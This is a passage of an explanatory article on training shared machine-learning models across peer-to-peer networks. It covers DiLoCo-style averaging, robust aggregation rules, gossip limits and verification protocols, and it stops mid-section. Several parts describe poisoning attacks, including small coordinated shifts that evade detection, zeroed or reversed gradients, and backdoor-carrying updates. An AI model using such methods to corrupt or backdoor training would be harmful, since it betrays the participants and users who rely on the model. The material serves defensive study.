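# Governing and Safeguarding Peer-to-Peer Networks That Train a Shared Machine-Learning Model

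## What is a training network without a central operator, and how does it work?

A decentralised training network is a group of independently owned computers that train one machine-learning model together over the internet, with no central coordinator. Each member is a node, which is one computer or one owner's group of computers. Large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, are normally trained in data centres where a single company controls all the chips and connects them with special high-speed cables. In a decentralised network, a protocol (a published set of rules that every node's software follows) replaces the company, and the nodes communicate over ordinary internet connections. Existing networks only partly meet this definition, but since late 2024 several groups have trained models of roughly 8 to 72 billion parameters this way, hoping to reduce the control that a few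 rich companies have over advanced AI.

### What training does

A language model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training. A computer feeds the model a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each next token. A number called the loss measures how far off the predictions were. The computer then works out how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. In one training step, the computer uses the gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A large training run takes around a hundred thousand steps.

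Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so engineers copy the model onto many chips, give each copy a different share of the text, and average the gradients after every step. This method, called data parallelism, is too slow over the internet because the gradients take longer to send than to compute. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model with ten billion weights over links of 500 megabits to 4 gigabits a second. At four bytes per weight, the gradients come to 40 gigabytes, which would take more than ten minutes to send at the lower speed, while each node took about 23 seconds to compute a step.

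### One round over the internet

The remedy is to communicate less often. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each group of machines trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging anything, and most later networks build on this method.

Every node starts a round with the same weights. Each node trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps. H is fixed in advance, and was 500 in DiLoCo's main experiments, 100 in INTELLECT-1 and 30 in the later run Covenant-72B. The node then subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get its pseudo-gradient, which is the total change over those steps. It compresses and shares the pseudo-gradient instead of sending a gradient at every step. The network averages the pseudo-gradients, and each node applies the average to the old weights, so that all nodes hold the same model again.

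In the notation of Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, slightly simplified, node r computes

$$\Delta_r = \theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_r$$

and the shared model moves to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \Delta_r$$

Here θ is the full list of weights, R is the number of nodes, and α is a step size that sets how far the model follows the average. The formula that combines the nodes' updates into one is called the aggregation rule, and in this case it is the plain mean.

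For example, suppose three nodes train a model with two weights, currently 1.0 and 2.0. After H local steps, node A holds (0.7, 2.2), node B (0.9, 2.0) and node C (0.8, 2.4). Subtracting each node's new weights from the old ones gives pseudo-gradients of (0.3, −0.2), (0.1, 0.0) and (0.2, −0.4), which average to (0.2, −0.2). With α = 1, the shared model becomes (0.8, 2.2), the same result as averaging the three nodes' weights directly. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one, because plain averaging did worse in its tests.

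Averaging separately trained models does not always produce a useful one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, tested this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Averaging two networks with different random starting weights gave a bad model. When the two started from the same weights and trained on different data, the average performed better than either network alone. This is why participants must start each round with identical weights.

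Compression reduces traffic further. INTELLECT-1's nodes rounded each number in the pseudo-gradient from four bytes to one. Together with exchanging only every hundred steps, that cut traffic 400-fold. Covenant-72B's nodes compressed more heavily, dividing the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 numbers and sending only the 64 with the largest absolute values in each. Each number sent took 2 bits for a crudely rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so each chunk shrank from 131,072 bits at full precision to 896, about 146 times less. Nodes save what they don't send, so small but persistent changes eventually get through. If node A in the example sends only its largest entry, 0.3, it stores the unsent −0.2, shrinks it slightly, and adds it to its next pseudo-gradient.

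Networks exchange updates in different ways. INTELLECT-1's nodes formed a ring and passed partial sums around it until every node had the total. Covenant-72B's nodes uploaded their updates to a commercial storage service and downloaded the ones selected for that round. In INTELLECT-1, a hundred local steps took 38 minutes. The exchange took a median of 103 seconds among nodes in the United States, which left 96% of their time for computing. Across three continents it took a median of 469 seconds, which left 83%.

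*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies drift further apart the longer they train alone, so as H grows, their average looks less like the update that tightly synchronised training would have produced. The resulting loss in quality was small in DiLoCo's own experiments, where raising H from 50 to 1,000 worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, by 2.9%. With eight nodes and H at 500, DiLoCo reached slightly lower perplexity than ordinary data parallelism did with the same amount of computation (15.02 against 15.30). But those models had at most 400 million parameters, and INTELLECT-1's engineers chose H = 100 as a conservative setting.

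### Splitting the model by layers

In the layout described so far, every node holds the whole model. For a model with 72 billion weights, Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips. The other layout needs less hardware per node. A language model is a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input, so a network can cut the stack into slices and give each node one.

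*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of this kind that trained a model called Pluralis-8B, cut into seven slices. A small program called a trainer, which holds no weights, sends a piece of text to a node with the first slice. That node does its part of the calculation and returns the intermediate numbers, called activations. The trainer forwards these to a node with the second slice, and so on to the last, which computes the loss. The gradient calculation then runs back along the same route, and each node keeps the gradients for its own weights. Many nodes hold copies of the same slice and work on different texts at once. To stop the copies drifting apart, these nodes average a different twentieth of their weights every 20 steps, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps.

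This layout also has a traffic problem, because activations cross the internet for every piece of text rather than once a round. Agora compresses them about a hundredfold. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that using a larger model also helps. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the activations a node must send but roughly quadruples its computing, so there is more time to complete each transfer while the nodes compute. The paper's network also replaced the fixed chain of machines with a new route for each batch, so that when a node was lost, its traffic went to another node with the same slice of the model. Training stops only if some slice has no node left.

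Slicing matters for ownership as well as hardware, because in the whole-model layout every participant can keep a finished copy. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues that people will not pay to train something that others can take for free. The paper proposes unextractable models, which are split among nodes so that nobody can assemble a usable copy for less than the cost of training one from scratch. Slicing alone does not guarantee this, because a participant might collect the slices one at a time.

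### Three things called consensus

Writers on these networks use "consensus" for three separate matters, and a network can have one without the others.

Ledger consensus is agreement on a shared record. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, with rules for agreeing on each new entry without trusting one another. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the company's Psyche network runs its coordinator as a smart contract (a program that the blockchain's computers run) on the Solana blockchain. The contract lists the members, moves the run from phase to phase and supplies the random numbers that decide who trains on which data. Weights and updates are far too large for a ledger, so nodes send them by other routes. The ledger can therefore correctly record that a node took part in a round even if the update it sent was useless.

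Weight consensus means that the nodes hold the same current model. In Covenant-72B it was exact by design, because every node applied the same selected updates to the same old weights. It is approximate in Psyche, where the nodes' models differ very slightly, and in Agora, where the copies of a slice are "kept in consensus" only by the periodic averaging.

People also have to agree on the rules, since no formula determines what data to use, how large H should be, whom to admit, or when to change course. INTELLECT-1's team changed the data mix about four-fifths of the way through, and when 4 of 12 nodes dropped out at once, it chose to go back to a saved copy of the model. Covenant-72B's team held the learning rate (the size of each local step) constant for 13,500 steps because fewer nodes had joined than planned, and later lowered α from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled. These were sensible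 engineering decisions, and a small group of organisers made each one.

### Who coordinates, who may join, who gets paid

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates conflate the two kinds of training in the title. Distributed training takes place at several distant sites under one coordinating organisation. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and power shortages are pushing other large companies to do the same. Decentralised training uses computers contributed by a community, with no central coordinator. The technical methods overlap almost entirely, but decentralised training has no one in charge whom a regulator, or anyone else, could contact.

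The label fits loosely by that test. Kryś and colleagues classify INTELLECT-1 as decentralised training, yet its nodes were in one private network and reported every two seconds to a master record of which nodes were online. They add that no protocol had become fully decentralised by mid-2025. Avraham and colleagues write that their own run a year later "was not decentralized" and depended on nodes that their company operated.

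Networks also differ in whom they admit. A whitelisted network admits only approved participants, while a permissionless one admits anyone who follows the protocol. A permissionless network can still be expensive to join, as the eight-B200 requirement shows, and it may not use everything members send. Covenant-72B merged updates from at most 20 nodes per round, chosen by a validator, a node that scores the others' contributions.

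Networks also differ in why people take part. Volunteers have given computing time to science for decades. Long puts the peak of Folding@home, a protein-simulation project that grew rapidly early in the Covid-19 pandemic, at 1.2 exaFLOPS, or 1.2 billion billion arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. The chips that Meta alone planned to own by the end of 2024 came to roughly 350 exaFLOPS. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, drew about 17 gigawatts of electricity in 2022, about 70 times what Meta's chips would draw at full power. Long concludes that only payment can gather enough computing power to rival the big companies. The comparison shows that payment attracts hardware, but it is weaker evidence that payment attracts hardware suited to training, because Bitcoin's machines perform a single simple calculation, hardly need to communicate, and produce answers that anyone can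 check immediately.

### From federated learning to the runs of 2024–2026

The averaging step comes from federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2016 for mobile phones. Each phone trained a copy of the model on private data, such as typed messages, and sent only the changes to the model to a central server, which averaged them. The data stayed on the phone, but users still had to trust the server.

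Hivemind, a software library for training over the internet, removed the central server and used volunteers' machines as nodes. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes using it to train a Bengali language model, sahajBERT, with 40 volunteers and 91 devices in eight days. The model had 17 million parameters and performed comparably to much larger models on two Bengali tests. The project kept a list of approved members and needed at least one reliable "backbone" machine always online so that new participants could join. Nobody was paid, and Long notes that, with Hivemind generally, anyone could take the trained weights.

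Blockchains also came into decentralised training through federated learning, mostly as a defence against dishonest participants. In Biscotti, a 2018 design, peers recorded each round's update in a blockchain they ran themselves. Swarm Learning, published in 2021, let hospitals train a shared diagnostic model without pooling patient records. It used a blockchain to admit members and to choose which of them would merge the weights each time. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) combined DiLoCo with Hivemind's software, training across continents and scaling the method up to 1.1 billion parameters.

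INTELLECT-1 followed within months. The company Prime Intellect organised the run, using computing donated by 30 sponsors. It lasted 42 days in October and November 2024, starting with 4 nodes and growing to 14, with 112 Nvidia H100 chips in total. When a new node joined, the others paused for up to an hour while it downloaded the current model. The system removed any node that sent no signal for six seconds. The finished model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Meta's first LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens in one place, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. The method worked at this size but did not yet match the best conventional results.

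Psyche Consilience, Nous Research's run, was four times larger and used a different method. Its nodes communicate after every step, but each sends only a compressed version of its momentum, the running average of its past gradients. The node uses a mathematical transform from JPEG image compression to pick out the strongest components, then sends their positions and signs. It begins the next step while the previous results are still in transit. Training runs in blocks of hundreds of steps. In each block, the coordinator waits for enough members, they load the model and train, designated witnesses confirm who took part, and some members save a copy of the model. Nous Research planned to train on 20 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues, a rival team, tested a copy saved after 1.2 trillion tokens, when the run was unfinished. Despite the model's size, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than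 guessing among four answers.

| Run | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Each node held | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Whole model | Approved participants only |
| Psyche Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion in the copy tested; 20 trillion planned | Whole model | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Whole model | Anyone with about eight B200 chips or more |
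| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | One of seven slices | Anyone with a fast enough connection, for the middle slices only |

All four are small compared with commercial training. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3 405B, well over a hundred times INTELLECT-1's peak. In an October 2026 survey for the Decentralization Research Center, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen reviewed the alternatives to big-company AI and found that frontier training was still concentrated.

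### What can go wrong

The owner of a data centre can trust its own machines, set the rules and take responsibility for the product. A training network without such an owner has four kinds of problems.

Some updates will be faulty or hostile, and a plain mean does not filter them out. If node C in the example had reported (30, −0.4) instead of (0.2, −0.4), the first weight would have moved from 1.0 to about −9.1. Nodes may also claim work they never did, which is more tempting once the network pays for it, and Nous Research calls practical verification an open problem. Members may disagree about data, admission or money, and nobody has the authority to settle the dispute. The finished model may also do harm, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards or because it runs on a network that no single party can switch off.

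## How can nodes agree on one model when some of them send false updates?

An update is a list of billions of numbers, and nothing in the list shows whether the sender trained honestly. A faulty chip, corrupted data or a hostile owner can produce a bad update. Computer scientists call a node Byzantine if it may deviate from the protocol in any way, whatever the cause. When they analyse a defence, they usually assume that the Byzantine nodes know the aggregation rule, see what every honest node sends and coordinate their own messages, so a defence that works under these assumptions also works against accidental faults.

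A single dishonest node can ruin a plain average. Suppose five nodes report an update to a single weight. Four honest nodes send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a dishonest node sends −50. The mean is −9.2. The dishonest node can also set the mean to any value it chooses. The honest values add up to 4.0, so to make the mean 3 it sends 5 × 3 − 4.0 = 11. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a dishonest node can do this to any fixed weighted average, so giving nodes different weights doesn't help unless the network already knows which node should have a weight of zero.

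### Rules that limit a liar's influence

The usual remedy is an aggregation rule that limits the effect of extreme values. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two simple rules that treat each model weight separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the reported numbers and takes the middle one, which is 1.0 in the example. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the numbers at each end and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one at each end removes −50 and 1.1 and gives an average of about 0.97.

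If the liar now sends 0.8, which looks unremarkable, trimming removes that value and the highest honest one, 1.1. The average of the rest is again about 0.97, below the honest nodes' mean of 1.0. Trimming therefore limits the harm but doesn't eliminate it. The median stays at 1.0 only because two honest nodes both sent that value. If the honest values had been 0.9, 0.97, 1.03 and 1.1, a low false value would have moved the median to 0.97 and a high one would have moved it to 1.03.

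Some harm is unavoidable under any rule. Yin and colleagues showed that, with m machines holding n data points each and a share α of liars, the error in estimating an average cannot fall below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The first term is the error caused by machines that send false updates, and adding machines does not reduce it if the share of false senders stays the same. The second is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as machines join. In practice the loss can be small. In one experiment, 40 machines trained a classifier of handwritten digits, and 5% of them used wrong labels. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with the plain mean, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

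Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead of single weights, treating each update as a point in space. To tolerate f lying nodes among n, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. In the example, each update has two such neighbours, so an honest 1.0 scores 0.01 and −50 scores about 5,192. Krum uses only the nearest neighbours because two lying nodes could defeat a simpler rule that added up the distances to all the other updates. One would send a remote update that shifts the centre of the whole group, and the other would send an update at that shifted centre, which the rule would select.

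Krum discards all but one update, so engineers often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring ones. Multi-Krum was already in use when *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it is robust, nine years after Krum appeared.

Centred clipping keeps every update but limits how hard each one can pull. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced it. The rule starts from a guess x and measures how far each update g lies from it. It shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius τ to exactly τ, moves the guess by the average difference, and repeats until the pulls balance:

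$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i - x)\,\min\left\{1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i - x\rVert}\right\} = 0$$

With τ = 0.2, the example settles at 0.95, where the honest nodes' pulls of 0.05, 0.15, −0.05 and 0.05 balance the liar's pull, which is limited to −0.2 however extreme its number. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) states that a large τ makes the rule behave like the mean, while a small one brings it close to a type of median.

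| Rule | Result if the liar sends −50 | Result if the liar sends 0.8 | Main assumptions about honest updates | Liars tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −9.2 | 0.96 | None | None |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 1.0 | Limited variance and skew | Under half, minus an allowance for noise |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 | Extreme values are very rare | At most the fraction trimmed at each end, which must be under half |
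| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | Same distribution for all nodes; noise small compared with the gradient | f liars if 2f + 2 < n, so just under half |
| Centred clipping, τ = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | Limited variance; a suitable τ | Under half in Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, which also bans liars |

None of these rules can tolerate a majority of liars, because a coordinated majority looks just like the honest group.

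### Small lies and honest outliers

Honest updates vary because each node trains on different text, and a false update can go undetected if it stays within that variation. "A Little Is Enough" (Baruch et al., 2019) describes an attack of this kind. The malicious nodes all shift their updates in the same direction, each by less than the natural variation among honest nodes, so no single round looks suspicious. Over many rounds, the honest nodes' random errors cancel out while the malicious shifts add up.

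Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no aggregation rule can fully stop false updates if it uses only the current round's updates. If a share δ of nodes send false updates and the noise in honest updates has variance σ², the remaining error is at least of the order of δσ²/μ, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The result covers the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. In their experiments, centred clipping also did worse when it kept no information from earlier rounds. They propose that each node send momentum, a running average of its gradients. If each new average gives nine-tenths of its weight to the old one, the standard deviation of independent noise falls to less than a quarter of its original value, while a constant bias stays the same size and so becomes easier to detect.

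This remedy requires the nodes that send false updates to keep the same identities. Karimireddy and colleagues note that no algorithm could converge if different nodes could send false updates in each round. They suggest registering all participants in advance, which a permissionless network by definition doesn't do.

A related problem arises when only some nodes take part in each round, because dishonest nodes can form a majority by chance. If a fifth of the nodes in a large network are dishonest and each round draws ten nodes at random, this will happen in about six rounds out of every thousand. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, point out that existing methods fail immediately in such a round. In their design, a central server stores the last momentum of every absent node and includes it in the calculation, so dishonest nodes remain a minority. This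 design gave the best accuracy in tests where 20% of nodes were dishonest and a tenth of all nodes took part in each round.

These rules can also fail when every node is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. The median and Krum kept choosing updates from the two most common classes, and the model never learned the other eight. Any rule based on the middle of the group treats rare but valid information as an error. When nodes train a language model, the only one with text in an uncommon language could look much like an attacker. The researchers warn about language tasks in particular, where extreme gradients are common and carry useful information.

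*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) explains that when honest nodes hold different kinds of data, the error of a single shared model stays above zero even if every node has unlimited examples. The paper's solution is to share only part of the model and let each participant adapt the rest to its own data. This suits hospitals or phones better than a network meant to produce one common model. Such a network can instead let every node draw from the same public dataset, as Gorbunov and colleagues do, but then it cannot use private data.

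### Removing the server

The rules above were designed for a trusted server that collects the updates, applies the rule and sends everyone the same result. Without one, nodes can average by gossip. Each node repeatedly replaces its weights with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\, x_j^{t}$$

Here x is a node's current value, t counts the exchanges, and W is the weight that node i gives to node j's value. Suppose A, B and C stand in a line and hold 0, 3 and 6. Each node gives a weight of one third to each neighbour's value and the remaining weight to its own. After one exchange they hold 1, 3 and 5, and after two they hold about 1.7, 3 and 4.3. The values approach the average of 3, even though A and C never exchange values directly.

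A server receives one message from each node, but in gossip a dishonest node can send different messages to different neighbours. It can push one half of the network up and the other half down, so that the honest nodes drift apart instead of agreeing on a wrong model. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) concludes that the effect depends on how much weight honest nodes give to their links with dishonest ones, and no longer on the share of dishonest nodes in the whole network.

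One example has two large groups of honest nodes, A and B. The nodes within each group are all connected to one another, but only one link joins the groups. A single dishonest node also has one link to each group. All members of A hold 0. If B also holds 0, the true average is 0, and the dishonest node pretends to speak for a third group whose members all hold 1. If B holds 1, the true average is 0.5, and the dishonest node pretends that the third group holds 0. In both cases, A appears to be linked to one group holding 0 and another holding 1. A must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so its answer is off by at least 0.25 in one of them, however large the honest groups are.

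In ClippedGossip, a method by He and colleagues, each node shrinks large differences between its neighbours' model parameters and its own before averaging. The remaining error grows with the weight of dishonest nodes' links and with the differences between honest nodes' data, and it grows steeply as the network becomes less well connected.

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) gives a limit on how many dishonest nodes gossip can tolerate. Let b be the largest total weight of links that any honest node has with dishonest ones. Let μ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, which is low when cutting a few links would almost split that part. If 2b ≥ μ, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement for every network with those values of b and μ. When all nodes are connected with equal weights, this means that fewer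 than a third of them can be dishonest. The best practical rule in the paper needs 4b < μ, which in the same network means fewer than a fifth. The paper's rules that reach the one-third limit need to know in advance which nodes are honest, and whether a practical rule can reach it is an open question. The experiments used small image-classification tasks.

One third is also the limit for classical Byzantine agreement. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in 1982 that honest nodes exchanging unsigned messages are guaranteed to agree on one value only if fewer than a third of all nodes are faulty. Their theorem doesn't address whether that value is a useful update. Gaucher and colleagues study whether honest nodes move closer to their own average, and their limit is one third only when every node is connected to every other. The limit for server-based rules can approach one half, because each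 node has to send its update to the same place.

Some classical requirements for agreement are impractical for machine learning. One requires the final value to lie within the smallest convex region containing all the honest nodes' starting values. With d weights and f dishonest nodes, this can take at least (d + 2)f + 1 nodes. A model the size of INTELLECT-1 could need about ten billion nodes to tolerate a single dishonest one. Gaucher and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that the average distance to the right answer decrease.

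### Hashes, spot checks and bans

A network without a server can regain some of a server's advantages if nodes broadcast signed commitments that everyone can compare. Gorbunov and colleagues built a complete protocol on this idea. It uses hashes, short fingerprints that change if any number in the data changes. The protocol assumes that fewer than half of the nodes are dishonest and that all nodes have the same training data.

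1. Each node computes a gradient on a batch that a public random seed assigns to it, so that anyone can repeat the calculation later.
2. The node cuts its gradient into as many parts as there are nodes and broadcasts a signed hash of each part. It can no longer alter the gradient unnoticed.
3. It sends the first part to the first node, the second part to the second, and so on. Each recipient checks the hashes, combines all the copies of its part by centred clipping, broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
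4. The nodes jointly draw a random number that no one can predict or control, and use it to choose a random direction. For each part, every node broadcasts its own clipped difference from the result, measured along that direction. If the recipient did the clipping correctly, these numbers add up to zero.
5. Everyone applies the combined update. The random number then appoints some nodes as validators and assigns each of them one node to check. A validator skips its own work in the next step and recomputes the other node's gradient.
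6. If the hashes don't match, the validator broadcasts an accusation, and all nodes repeat the calculation. They ban the accused node if the accusation is right and the accuser if it is false.

The one-weight example shows how the zero test works. At the correct result of 0.95, the five clipped differences are 0.05, 0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and −0.2, which add up to zero. If a dishonest recipient announced 0.90 instead, the differences would be 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and −0.2, which add up to 0.2.

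Some offences leave no proof, such as refusing to send data to one particular neighbour. In these cases, a node may demand another's removal, but it must leave too. Honest nodes do this only to real offenders, so each pair that leaves includes at least one dishonest node. For example, if 7 of 16 nodes are dishonest and one of them leaves to remove an honest node, 6 of the remaining 14 are dishonest, a slightly smaller share than before.

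Clipping limits the harm an attacker can do in one round, and the random checks limit how many rounds it can expect to remain in the network. The extra messages are small because their size depends on the number of nodes, not the number of weights. The protocol requires newcomers to compute correct gradients for many consecutive steps before their work counts, to stop one attacker from joining under many false names. An attacker's influence then depends on its computing power, although Gorbunov and colleagues describe this requirement as a heuristic.

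In tests of the protocol, 7 of 16 nodes sent false updates. When the nodes were training an image classifier, the network usually banned all seven within 150 steps of the start of an attack, and accuracy recovered. One validator per step was enough against every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two, or an eighth of the network's computing. ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, also recovered from the attacks tested on it. Those tests did not include "A Little Is Enough" because it was hard to run efficiently across separate machines.

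In *Biscotti*, Shayan, Fung and colleagues assign filtering to committees. The network draws each committee at random, favouring peers with more stake, which here means reputation earned by contributing. Committee members run Multi-Krum, and a majority of them must sign an update for it to be accepted. When 30% of peers deliberately mislabelled their data, the model learned as well as an unattacked one, and the defence worked with up to 35% of peers doing so.

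If dishonest nodes hold 30% of the stake, they will form a majority on a three-member committee about a fifth of the time. In Shayan and colleagues' experiments, training was slower at first with committees that small, but the delay disappeared with 26 members. However, the models had only 25 and 7,850 parameters, a trusted party had to set up the network, and the design did not cover attackers who adapt to the defence. Shayan and colleagues also state that Multi-Krum guarantees convergence when 2f + 2 < n, but Blanchard and colleagues proved that result for Krum, and Multi-Krum had no such proof at the time.

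Biscotti also had to hide individual updates from the committee, since an update can reveal private training data. In other serverless designs, all nodes or a random committee use cryptography to apply a robust rule without seeing one another's updates. *Giskard* (2026) offers a newer way to provide both robustness and privacy in large networks, but warns that the combined update can still leak information once the nodes decrypt it.

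### Do the guarantees reach large language models?

None of the proofs described so far covers a run like Covenant-72B, for several separate reasons.

One limitation of the median and the trimmed mean is that their guarantees weaken as the number of weights grows. Both rules check one weight at a time, so they do not detect a dishonest node that makes every weight slightly wrong. Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median applies only if the machines outnumber the model's weights by more than four to one. The trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to the number of weights. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that the worst-case error of both rules is larger than that of the best possible estimators by the square root of the number of weights, a factor of about 268,000 for a model with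 72 billion weights.

Better estimators examine whole updates in every direction, and they have become faster. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses one called RandEigen, whose running time is roughly proportional to the number of nodes times the number of weights, but large layers still had to be split.

Krum's guarantee holds only if the noise in honest nodes' gradient estimates is small enough relative to the true gradient. When one of five nodes sends false updates, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be more than 4.2 times as long as the typical error in an honest node's estimate. With 20 nodes, the most that Covenant-72B merged in a round, the factor is 14 if six send false updates. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, which makes the condition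 harder to meet.

The proofs also don't cover local training, because they assume that honest nodes send unbiased estimates of the gradient at the current weights. A node that trains locally sends a pseudo-gradient, which is not such an estimate because the weights change over the many steps it covers. Local training also makes spot checks take more computation. In INTELLECT-1, a validator would have had to repeat 38 minutes of training to check one node's update for one round.

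A rule can work even when its guarantee doesn't apply. Yin and colleagues trained a digit classifier with far more weights than the 40 machines they used, well outside the condition for the median, and the median still worked. The real runs, however, provide little evidence either way. Covenant-72B rescaled updates by their median norm, or length, before averaging them. This stops one huge update from dominating but doesn't protect against an update of normal length that points the wrong way. Such an update may carry a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on certain inputs.

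*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) still lists trust at the scale of large language models among the field's open problems. The paper's system, tested on models of up to about a billion parameters, uses a central server.

### When the model is split by layers

If each node holds only a slice of the model, most messages carry activations or their gradients and never pass through an aggregation rule. If the node with the third slice returns zeros, every later slice computes on bad input, and the honest nodes holding those slices may appear to be at fault. Robust averaging among the copies of one slice happens too late to prevent this.

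Crashes are an easier problem than false updates, because a crashed node can be detected when it stops responding, while a node that sends false updates still responds on time. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) addresses crashes, describing a network that routes work around failed nodes and trains models of up to 7 billion parameters.

*SENTINEL*, by Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) at Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, places trusted verifier nodes between the slices of the model. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it and compares every new message with that average in four ways. It adjusts its alarm thresholds to the recent spread of normal messages. A node is banned after one extreme deviation or five milder ones, though 100 clean steps cancel a violation. When a verifier catches a bad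 message, it alerts the verifiers further along so that they don't penalize honest nodes for passing on the damage.

In tests on a 600-million-parameter model, a quarter of the 128 workers were malicious. The loss was 3.82 without an attack. When the malicious workers sent zeros as activations, the loss was 11.76 without verifiers and 3.81 with them, and the malicious workers were banned after six or seven steps. In the largest test, with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, the loss ended at 3.71 under attack, compared with 3.67 without one.

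The verifiers detected none of the nodes that reversed their gradients or flipped some of the signs at random, and the loss rose to between 3.89 and 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that an attack too weak to detect can do only limited harm. These figures broadly fit that claim, though the runs lasted only 5,000 steps. The system also raised false alarms. In one test on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, more than 60% of the nodes it identified as malicious were honest.

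The system also requires honesty from the verifiers, the nodes holding the first and last slices, and everyone who takes part in the first thousand steps. Pluralis-8B likewise let outsiders hold only the middle slices. Nodes with copies of the same slice still have to average their weights, and a rule such as Krum must protect that step separately.

Finally, more than half of the nodes holding each slice must be honest, which is a much stricter requirement than an honest majority across the whole network. The main tests placed exactly two malicious nodes among the eight copies of each of 16 slices. If those 32 nodes had been placed at random among the 128 positions, at least one slice would have lost its honest majority with a probability of more than 80%.

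## How can a network check that a node did the work it claims?

Paying nodes for their work gives them a reason to fake it. Training uses electricity and expensive chips, but a node can make up an update for almost nothing. It can lightly alter its update from the previous round, or train for 10 steps and claim 100. Robust aggregation rules such as the median or Krum do little to stop this, because a node that fakes work doesn't need to steer the model in any particular direction.

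Some networks score each update by how much it improves the model and ignore how the node made it. Checking the work itself is harder. Having a second node repeat everything at least doubles the computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) notes that a client with a trusted checker powerful enough to repeat the whole job could have given the checker the job instead. Practical methods therefore repeat only part of the work or look for evidence that requires less computation.

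Testing the finished model takes little compute but can easily miss tampering. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tampered with the training of an image classifier so that it would give chosen wrong answers on ten target images. All ten attacks worked, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

### Why honest machines disagree

Repeating a calculation on another machine often gives a slightly different answer, even if both machines run it correctly. Chips store numbers in a form of scientific notation, with a limited number of significant digits (the mantissa) and a power of two (the exponent). They round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result.

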